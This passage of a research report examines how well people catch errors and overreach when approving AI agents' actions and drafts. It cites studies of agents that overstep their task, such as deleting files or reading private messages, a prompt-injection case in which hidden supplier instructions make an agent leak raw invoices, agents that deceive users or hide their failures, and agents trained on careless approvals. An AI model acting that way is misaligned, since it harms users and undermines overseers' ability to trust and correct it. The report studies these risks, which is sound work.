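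In the automated-review condition, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who then approved them 46.1% of the time. The result therefore reflects the participants' decisions more than the model's ability to detect overreach. In Anthropic's study, the automated check could block an action itself, whereas here it could only refer the action to a person.

The table gives the share of people who approved each overreaching action when a prompt asked them about it.

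| Action | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
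| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Some of these approvals were reasonable. Most people would be glad of the call to the airport, even though it was outside the assigned tasks. Without that item, the per-action group's approval rate falls from 40.3% to 32.4%, so people stopped about two-thirds of the more objectionable actions. They also allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, which shows they weren't just refusing everything.

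### Why "ask me first" gave little protection

Yan's participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote in advance. Those rules send the decision back to the user later as an ordinary permission prompt, so the user still has to decide while the agent is waiting, when it may be harder to think calmly.

The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreaching actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31, and their "do it automatically" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered approval prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Those approvals accounted for nine in ten of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

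Participants could have chosen "never" for the private-information category without blocking any necessary actions, since none fell into it. Only 10 of the 35 did, while 23 chose "ask me first". That choice was reasonable because they couldn't have known which actions they would need, but it didn't protect them. Before the day began, participants had also answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone had said "never" to an action that later reached them as a prompt, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

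A change in wording may explain some of these reversals. The earlier question described the assistant reading private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch". The later prompt said only "Read your private messages", leaving out the fact that made the action objectionable.

It is harder to explain why this group approved more than the others, who saw the same descriptions. Its prompts left out actions that "never" rules had blocked, so the most cautious decisions are missing from the 66.8%. But this does not explain the group's lower blocking rate, which includes those automatic blocks. The later recruitment of extra people for this group does not explain it either, because the gap was slightly larger among the participants Yan had assigned at random. Perhaps people relaxed once they had set some rules. They felt as much in control as the other groups did, and the rules saved them about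 seven prompts each but did not reliably save time overall.

### Why do the catch rates differ so much?

People in Yan's per-action group had no software background, but the share of bad actions they stopped was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers. This may be because they could understand what they were approving. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, while the testers had to interpret a computer command.

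A third experiment shows how much the information in a prompt matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine unless the approver knows where the file's contents came from. The helmet importer's payment could go wrong in the same way if the supplier and amount were right but the agent had taken the account number from a forged email.

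Volunteers who saw a conventional short prompt approved 55.0% of the malicious requests. Approvals fell to 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. A fourth version presented the same facts as a summary of the action's consequences. Approvals fell to 24.2% with that version, although this last drop could be due to chance. Volunteers given more information took about twice as long over each decision as those with the short prompt, and refused slightly more of the legitimate requests.

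| Experiment | Harmful requests | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, command prompts | one per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, per-action approval | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence summary | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

Information alone cannot explain the difference, because even the volunteers with the short prompt did three times as well as Anthropic's testers. How often harmful requests appear probably matters too. People who find that every second or third request is harmful soon learn to look for the next one, whereas the testers saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. Hossain and colleagues warn that approving out of habit would become the main risk if violations were as rare as they are in practice. However, none of these experiments varied only the frequency of harmful requests.

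Anthropic's testers missed about five dangerous commands in six even early in their sessions, so repetition doesn't fully explain the gap either. They were trying to finish a coding task, and the prompts interrupted it. Yan's participants, by contrast, had been told to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", and the volunteers in the third experiment only had to review requests. People are likely to examine an action more carefully when their job is to judge it than when it interrupts their work.

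A smaller study with encouraging results fits this explanation. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people completed some web tasks themselves and supervised an agent on others by watching recordings that they could stop. Each website contained one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing data. People avoided the manipulation more often when supervising the agent than when working alone in ten of the sixteen tasks, and less often in two. They almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order. But they noticed fewer of the manipulations than when working alone, because they watched the agent's actions and ignored the rest of the page. Part of the improvement may have come from the agent, which avoided many of the manipulations without help.

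People do even worse when the agent itself misleads them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of the 303 participants noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

The helmet manager's situation resembles that of Anthropic's testers in the ways that seem to matter most. Bad payments are rare, the agent's requests arrive in the middle of other work, and the prompt doesn't show where the account number came from. The manager has more to lose than the testers did, which should help. Suppose five of the 1,000 payments the agent proposes each year would go to the wrong account. The manager would stop fewer than one of them at the testers' catch rate, and three of them at the rate in Yan's per-action group.

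## How often do reviewers find errors in AI-drafted documents and code?

In two experiments that planted errors in AI-written work, reviewers missed most of them. Programmers fixed 39% of the hidden faults in an agent's code, and primary care doctors corrected about a third of the faulty AI-drafted replies to patients. Law students found most of the defects in court papers, but people had written those papers, and the students worked from a checklist. No published figure seems to exist for practising lawyers or auditors who review AI drafts.

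A draft gives its reviewer more information than a permission prompt does. The helmet manager can read the whole certificate, compare it with the test report and call the laboratory. People with similar opportunities often checked something, but not the part that contained the error.

### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks. A coding agent wrote the code directly into the file. Participants could read the code, change it, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Before they could submit each task, the code had to pass automatic checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functionality.

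In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct. In another two it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

The participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). The rate varied widely by task. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing code, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes because the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". A different choice of defects could easily have produced an average of 20% or 60%.

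More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company would therefore learn little by asking its approvers whether they are sure. Time was a better sign, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. But the longer figure includes time spent fixing the code, so it doesn't show that participants would have caught the missed defects with five more minutes.

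In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks on the code. In 23 cases, however, they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, such as the output of a well-chosen test. Of those 35 cases, there were five in which they failed to see what the evidence meant and four in which they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

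Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and their success rate then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks were relevant. Feedback may have caused the improvement, though practice probably contributed.

A visible failure also seemed to sharpen people's attention, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed its checks, but only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. The evidence for this drop is weak because all 11 cases came from the same six people, and even if the cases were independent, one success in 11 would be compatible with a true rate of about 40%. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure caught 39%. It would be odd if a failure followed by a success left people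 much worse at reviewing than no failure, so chance or the particular six people may explain much of the drop.

### Doctors and patient messages

Many health systems now use AI to draft replies to the messages that patients send through online portals. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington reviewed 18 such drafts. Four of the 18 contained an error:

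- a misspelt medicine name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

The 20 doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. At least 13 missed each error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that only five noticed the problem with the child's reply. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

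Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. Someone who edits a draft may only be making it sound friendlier, so an edit doesn't show that they checked it for errors.

Doctors answering real patients seem to rely on the drafts much less. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 messages that 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting sent over 16 weeks. The clinicians started from the AI's draft 58% of the time, but only 227 of the messages, about a quarter, kept more than a tenth of its text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used the drafts little and nearly always edited them. A doctor who writes most of the reply has to think about the patient and so probably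 catches some errors. The simulation's miss rate may therefore be too high for ordinary practice, but neither source counts the errors that got through, so the size of any difference is unknown.

Clinicians do better when they already know what the draft should say. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a simulation it cites, editing each draft note took an average of 4.5 minutes. A doctor checking a note about their own patient can compare it with what they remember saying and hearing, but someone approving a contract or certificate drafted by an agent usually has no such memory to check against.

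### Court papers

The best evidence on legal documents comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the person suing can ask for a default judgment, a win without a contest. Defendants respond in only 6% of the debt cases there, so court staff are often the only people who check the claim. They spend about four minutes on each case, and the average file is 55 pages long.

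Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a request for default judgment. They found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have ended in a smaller award and 32% needed correcting before judgment. The 92 cases they selected at the request stage are a better sample for estimating how many bad requests the court stops. Six of those had a defect serious enough for rejection, and the court rejected none of the six.

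The researchers then gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Unaided students rejected the claim in eight of 11 reviews where the defect was that serious. The extra time and the checklist probably explain much of the difference from the court, although six and 11 are small numbers.

Some of the students also had an AI assistant, which recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each legal requirement and highlighted the passages it relied on. Across all the requirements, unaided students spotted a defect in 67 of 89 chances (75%), while students with the assistant did so in 75 of 89 (84%) and worked about a quarter faster. Most of the gain came from one requirement, that the amount requested should match the original complaint.

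More importantly for anyone approving AI output, Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they also accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. That is encouraging compared with the doctors' results. The students could check each recommendation against a highlighted passage and had to answer each requirement separately, so they could not approve a whole case at a glance. But the assistant was assessing documents, not writing them, and the study lasted four hours. Staff who used it for months might come to trust it more.

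Studies of lawyers' AI-assisted writing usually don't measure how often reviewers find errors. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 127 law students completed six assignments with and without AI. According to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), the finished work contained 11 hallucinations when students used OpenAI's o1-preview and three when they used Vincent AI, a tool that draws on legal sources. The share of errors the students caught can't be calculated without knowing how many they removed.

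Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, but used AI systems rather than people to look for them. GPT-5, now an older model, found 84.4% of the errors. Its combined score for catches and false alarms implies that roughly three in five of the citations it flagged were correct. The same excerpts would make a good test for lawyers.

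Fake citations are also the easiest kind of legal error to check. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented case, from errors of omission, such as a leading case the draft never mentions. A reviewer who looks up everything in the draft can still miss an omission, and may have to redo the research to find it. Some errors of commission are also hard to catch. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said a real case with a misleading summary was harder to detect than an obviously wrong citation.

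### Agents' code in real projects

Programmers usually propose a change to shared software through a pull request, which lets others review the code before it becomes part of the software. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI systems, and 16% had reviews in which a person took part.

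In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, a person took part in reviewing similar shares of each, 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. But about 26% of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as "fix this", compared with 2% on human work. People reviewed 6% of the agents' pull requests without any AI involvement, compared with 17% of the human ones.

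Someone may have read the code even if no review is recorded. A developer may have watched the agent write it, or read it and merged it without comment. A recorded review may consist only of "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which Duma and colleagues count in the same category as detailed criticism.

Other field studies measure review effort and acceptance rates. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, compared with 91.0% of human-written ones. Reviewers mostly rejected the agent's pull requests for reasons such as their size or the existence of a better alternative, so a rejection often doesn't mean they found a bug.

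*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) comes closest to a field test of what reviewers let through. It ran an automatic scanner over 675 pull requests. For the coding tool Cursor, the scanner flagged possible weaknesses in 11.1% of the accepted changes and 20.0% of the rejected ones. Reviewers may have screened out some of the worse code, though scanners raise false alarms and miss real faults, and a project can reject insecure code for an unrelated reason.

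### Which figures can be compared?

| Study | Reviewers and material | Errors | Share caught | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers, agent-written Python | planted, passed the checks | 39% | 5.8 minutes if missed, 10.8 if resolved |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 doctors, AI-drafted patient messages | planted | about 33% | – |
| Worledge and colleagues, students alone | law students, human-written court papers | natural | 75% | about 49 seconds per requirement |
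| Worledge and colleagues, students with AI | law students, the same kind of papers | natural | 84% | about 37 seconds per requirement |
| Worledge and colleagues, court audit | court staff, 92 real requests | natural, serious enough for rejection | 0 of 6 | about 4 minutes per case |
| *For the record* | clinicians, speech-recognition notes | natural | errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% | 4.5 minutes per note, in a simulation |
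| Duma and colleagues | GitHub users, 33,596 agent pull requests | natural, number unknown | unknown; a person took part in 16% | – |

The most reliable comparisons are within a single study, such as beginners against advanced programmers, or students with and without the assistant. The rows differ in too many ways to show that law students review better than doctors. For example, the students were looking for defects on a list, whereas the doctors had to notice for themselves that a reply was dangerous.

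A catch rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. The unaided students found 29 of 32 defects concerning the date of last payment, but 59% of their rejections on that point were wrong. At work, people who rejected that many good drafts would soon come under pressure to stop.

Researchers plant errors so that they know how many there are to find. But they also choose the kind and number of errors, which may not match ordinary work. Two-thirds of the programmers' tasks began with faulty code, and four of the doctors' 18 drafts contained errors, whereas a good agent might get one certificate in 30 wrong. As in the permission-prompt experiments, frequent errors may have made people check more carefully than they would in ordinary work, and low stakes may have made them check less carefully.

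Natural errors are more realistic than planted ones, but researchers have to find them all first. In the Los Angeles audit, three research assistants judged each case independently, taking an average of about 14 minutes each, and the majority decided. They agreed only moderately on some requirements, so a few of the "missed" defects may not have been defects. Natural AI errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations, in which AI drafts often missed clinical context. A reviewer who sees only the message and the draft lacks the same context.

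The catch rate depends on how much checking the reviewer does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, which caught none of the planted defects with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. It made about seven fewer look-ups when told that 3% of drafts were faulty instead of the true 30%. People may behave differently, but a human catch rate is also hard to interpret unless the time limit is reported.

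### Professions without a figure

Practising lawyers are the most surprising gap, given how many [courts have punished](#) for false citations.

Williams argues that deciding how much checking a lawyer should do requires knowing how often a tool fails, how badly, and how likely a reviewer is to notice. Existing studies, according to Williams, do not measure how likely reviewers are to notice. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), Indian law students who had come across fabricated citations said they verified AI output more often, but the survey did not test whether they found the errors.

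Research on auditors mostly concerns how far they trust AI, rather than how often they find its errors. Gies Business (2026) describes experiments in which auditors who felt that AI threatened their skills gave too little weight to good AI-supported advice. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose to test whether automation harms auditors' later judgement, but the proposal has no results yet.

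Evidence on the errors that human reviewers miss in contracts is only rough. Spellbook, which sells AI contract software, found drafting errors in 60% of more than 3,000 agreements that public companies had filed with the US securities regulator over two decades, and rated 2.5% of the errors as high-risk (Carolino, 2026, *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors*). Spellbook has an interest in finding errors, and its count excludes errors that reviewers had already corrected.

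There also seem to be no figures for people who sign product-safety certificates, so the helmet manager has to rely on figures from other work. To notice that a test report names last year's model, the manager has to compare a statement with an exhibit. The law students did something similar with debtors' addresses and found about two-thirds of the defects, 13 of 19 without the AI and 12 of 19 with it. Noticing that a "not" is missing from the indemnity clause is more like spotting the misspelt medicine name, which at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed.

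## Why do approvers miss errors?

Approvers miss errors partly because people are bad at noticing rare faults, and partly because they often lose more than they gain by checking carefully. Most of the evidence on the psychological causes comes from radiologists, other doctors, and volunteers searching pictures. Researchers have rarely tested these causes separately on people who approve AI agents' work.

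### Automation bias

Dratsch and colleagues tested automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The right suggestions presumably raised the higher figures, so these gaps don't show how much worse bad advice is than no advice.

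Training doesn't stop approvers from missing errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since only half of the recommendations they were offered contained errors, the gap on those cases may have been nearer 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

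People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes. This suggests that automation bias involves more than misplaced faith in machines. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes the bias to how people divide their attention. When people have several things to do, they shift attention away from whatever seems to be working.

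### Attention during long sessions

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand and report its rare irregular jumps. The British air force wanted to know whom to recruit to watch radar screens. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive in sessions of more than two hours. Detection fell markedly within the first 30 minutes, and *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* describes this decline as one of the most robust findings in attention research.

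The finding fits some approvers better than others. Someone who watches an agent work for two hours is much like a radar operator, whereas the helmet manager opens one file at a time and can take breaks. A detection rate can fall for more than one reason, as *Beyond detection rate* points out. People may get worse at telling a fault from normal activity, or they may become less willing to report one. An approver who has seen 50 harmless prompts might still recognise an odd one but want more evidence before refusing it.

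### Rare errors

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in pictures somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also affects experts. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in their ordinary clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

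Some of these misses happen because people respond too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had 20 people look for tools among other objects. Those who could not change their answers missed 10% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 31% when 2% did. Those who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed only 4% and 10%. Many had seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. An approver who notices a wrong account number just after approving it may be unable to undo the approval.

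Boredom also matters. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, regularly asked 60 people whether they had been thinking about something else during a search. Mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect (the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare), although the researchers think rarity probably has some direct effect too.

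Reading a certificate takes longer than glancing at a picture, which could make approvers less likely to miss rare errors. Fleck and Mitroff noted that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and that an earlier radiology study had found no significant effect of rarity on misses. But the later result with mammography specialists suggests that even experts doing slower work can miss targets more often when they are rare.

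A more accurate agent can make its reviewers less reliable and still leave fewer errors in the finished work. At Fleck and Mitroff's miss rates, a reviewer of 1,000 items would miss 50 errors if 50% of the items were faulty, 19 if 10% were, and about six if 2% were.

### Finished, fluent drafts

People's judgements tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. An AI draft arrives complete, so a manager sees the AI's indemnity clause before thinking about what it should say. The best evidence that this matters is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when the system pushed them to think for themselves, for example by making them answer before seeing the advice. They also liked those versions of the system least. The experiment used short decisions, so the effect could be larger or smaller for someone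 reading a whole contract.

Approvers may also mistake good writing for accuracy. In 2024, Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers from the website Stack Overflow. About half of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, and participants in a small user study overlooked them 39% of the time. Participants who preferred ChatGPT's answers often described them as thorough and well written. But the study did not vary the style while keeping the errors the same, so it cannot show that the style caused participants to overlook the errors. *Augmentation or erosion* calls the effect of fluent language a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly.

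### Loss of skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial plants and flight decks, but much of its argument applies to approving an agent's work. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to watch for faults and step in when they occur. This takes skill, which fades without practice. Bainbridge worried that the operators of the time were relying on what they had learned from running plants by hand, experience that later operators would not have. Similarly, a lawyer who has drafted contracts for 20 years may sense that an indemnity is missing a "not", while a junior who has only ever approved an agent's drafts may not know what a normal indemnity looks like.

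Bainbridge also noted that companies often install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then give the operator the "impossible task" of judging whether its decisions are acceptable. Paperwork doesn't help much, because people can write down readings without noticing what they are, just as an approver can initial a box without noticing what they are approving.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before they started using it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

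### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, combine these findings into the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents produce more than their supervisors can follow, so supervisors take shortcuts and approve out of habit. As people do less of the underlying work, they lose the knowledge needed to step in. Developers may then train agents on these careless approvals, which would reward confident, easily skimmed summaries and weaken the next review further.

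The evidence for each step comes from different kinds of technology.

| Step in the argument | Main evidence cited | Does it come from agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors take shortcuts and tire of prompts | interviews with developers, reports from AI companies and users | yes |
| They accept wrong suggestions | experiments on AI advice and earlier decision aids | mostly not |
| They lose track of what is happening | studies of automated control and unmanned vehicles | mostly not |
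| They lose skill | Bainbridge, the colonoscopy study, research on chatbots and essay writing | no |
| Agents learn to exploit weak review | studies of flattering chatbots and of agents that hide failures | partly, but nobody has shown the whole loop |

The main agent study behind the first step is *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu. The researchers interviewed 17 developers, who rarely watched their agents at work and mostly skimmed the logs when they did. Twelve worked at the same company as the researchers, and Passi also co-wrote the paper that relies on the study. Because each developer was interviewed only once, the study cannot show that anyone got worse over time. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, but that is evidence of fatigue over hours rather than loss of skill over months.

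The claim that supervising agents erodes skill is still an inference from evidence in factories and clinics. It is a reasonable inference, because skills fade with disuse whatever kind of machine does the work. The training loop is more speculative. Developers could break it by checking whether approved work was correct, which is why Mitchell and colleagues recommend auditing approvals.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that agents ask users to authorise actions rather than evaluate results, and are changing faster than people can adjust. Whether approvers adapt probably depends on feedback. The programmers who tested a coding agent improved after seeing which faults they had missed, but the helmet manager may never learn that a certificate was false.

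### When is a check worth making?

An alert, skilled and unbiased approver might still skip a check to save time. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats human attention as a limited resource that each approval request uses up. On this view, a check is worth making when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the item contains an error, *d* is the catch rate, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *c* is the cost of checking.

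Suppose 3% of the agent's helmet certificates are false, a ten-minute check catches half of the false ones, and ten minutes of the manager's time is worth $10. A false certificate costs the company an average of $40,000 in retesting, recalls and penalties, or $200,000 if injuries to cyclists are counted. It also exposes the manager to a one-in-ten chance of a reprimand that they would pay $500 to avoid, so their own expected loss is $50.

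| Whose losses count | *L* | Expected saving, *p* × *d* × *L* | Cost of the check, *c* | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's | $50 | $0.75 | $10 | no |
| The company's | $40,000 | $600 | $10 | yes |
| Everyone's, including cyclists' | $200,000 | $3,000 | $10 | yes |

In this invented example, the manager would check certificates only if they expected to lose more than about $667 personally from each false one. Over 200 certificates, a manager who never checks saves about 33 hours, worth $2,000, and costs the company $120,000 in losses that checking would have prevented.

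The manager also learns from experience to skip checks, because 97% of the certificates are accurate and nothing bad happens when those go unread. Someone Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their coding experiment said of an AI system, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

A check with a low catch rate can still be worthwhile. If the manager caught only 13.6% of the false certificates, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, each check would still save the company about $163. But the catch rate, *d*, tends to fall as errors become rarer. Between Fleck and Mitroff's most and least common targets, *p* fell 25-fold, while *p* × *d* fell about 33-fold. The cost *c* should also include delays and false alarms, which can easily cost more than the reading time.

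### The Learned Hand test

Courts sometimes use a similar rule to decide whether someone was negligent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was negligent if the burden of the precaution, *B*, in this case keeping someone on board, was less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*.

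Hand's *B* corresponds to *c*. His formula has no *d*, so it fits precautions that reliably work. The burden of a human check is better compared with the harm the check would prevent, which is *p* × *d* × *L*. Hand's *L* also includes other people's losses, so the manager cannot defend skipping the check by showing that it was not worth it to them personally. On the figures above, the manager saved $10 of time and exposed others to $3,000 of expected harm. The company was careless too if it allowed ten minutes for three items that needed much longer. Judges seldom have such exact figures, and some scholars reject the economic approach to negligence altogether.

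An approver was probably not careless in failing to look for an error they could not have caught. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from patterns no doctor can see, then asks a doctor to verify the result. Htin argues that *B*, the burden of checking, approaches infinity here, so the doctor is not negligent. It seems simpler to say that *d*, the chance that checking catches an error, is zero, because the doctor could study the scan for an hour without much burden and still learn nothing.

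But that does not excuse a doctor who signs a statement that they verified the result, because they could have refused to sign it. The hospital may also be at fault for relying on a check that could not work. Htin would hold organisations negligent for putting people in oversight roles that were not designed around human abilities.

Most missed errors are harder to classify, because a person could have caught them but many people would not. The standard in negligence law is what a reasonable person would have done, so tiredness alone does not excuse a manager. But if most doctors miss a misspelt medicine name, as they did in the patient-message simulation, missing it looks like ordinary human performance. Common practice is not a complete defence either. In 1932, Hand's court held tug owners responsible for not having working radios to receive storm warnings, although radios were not yet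 standard on tugs.

An approver who made a sensible check and missed an error is therefore in a much better position than one who made no check that could have found it. Failing to open the helmet certificate's test report was careless on almost any plausible figures. Overlooking a missing "not" after reading the whole contract is more forgivable, although the error may look obvious to a court after the loss. Htin warns that such hindsight is especially likely with AI, because often nobody can reconstruct why the system failed.

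### When is light checking sensible?

Light checking is sometimes good judgement. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said they checked less when little was at stake or the AI had done well before, and one interviewee would not use its output directly for high-priority work. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* gave their agents small tasks, which often made a quick glance workable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users more often let agents act without asking, but also interrupt them more often. The checking rule supports light checking in such cases. If an $80 stationery invoice has a 1% chance of being wrong and a check catches half of the errors, the check saves at most 40 cents on average.

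Checking less differs from neglect when the approver's attention rises with the stakes. A manager who spends 30 seconds each on the stationery invoice and the helmet certificate is not saving effort for the documents that matter more. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review time increases with the complexity of an agent's work, and whether reviewers ask for more information when more is at stake. It also matters whether the approver chose to check less. One of Dissanayake's interviewees, describing busy periods, admitted, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

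Trust in the agent also needs better evidence than a lack of complaints. Even if someone checked 200 of its certificates against the laboratory's records and found them all accurate, its error rate could plausibly still be about 1.5%. At that rate, each ten-minute check would save the company $300 on average. A check is worth less than $10 to the company only if fewer than one certificate in 2,000 is false. To be 95% confident of that, the company would need to verify about 6,000 certificates without finding an error.

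## Which AI-drafted documents and actions should wait for human approval?

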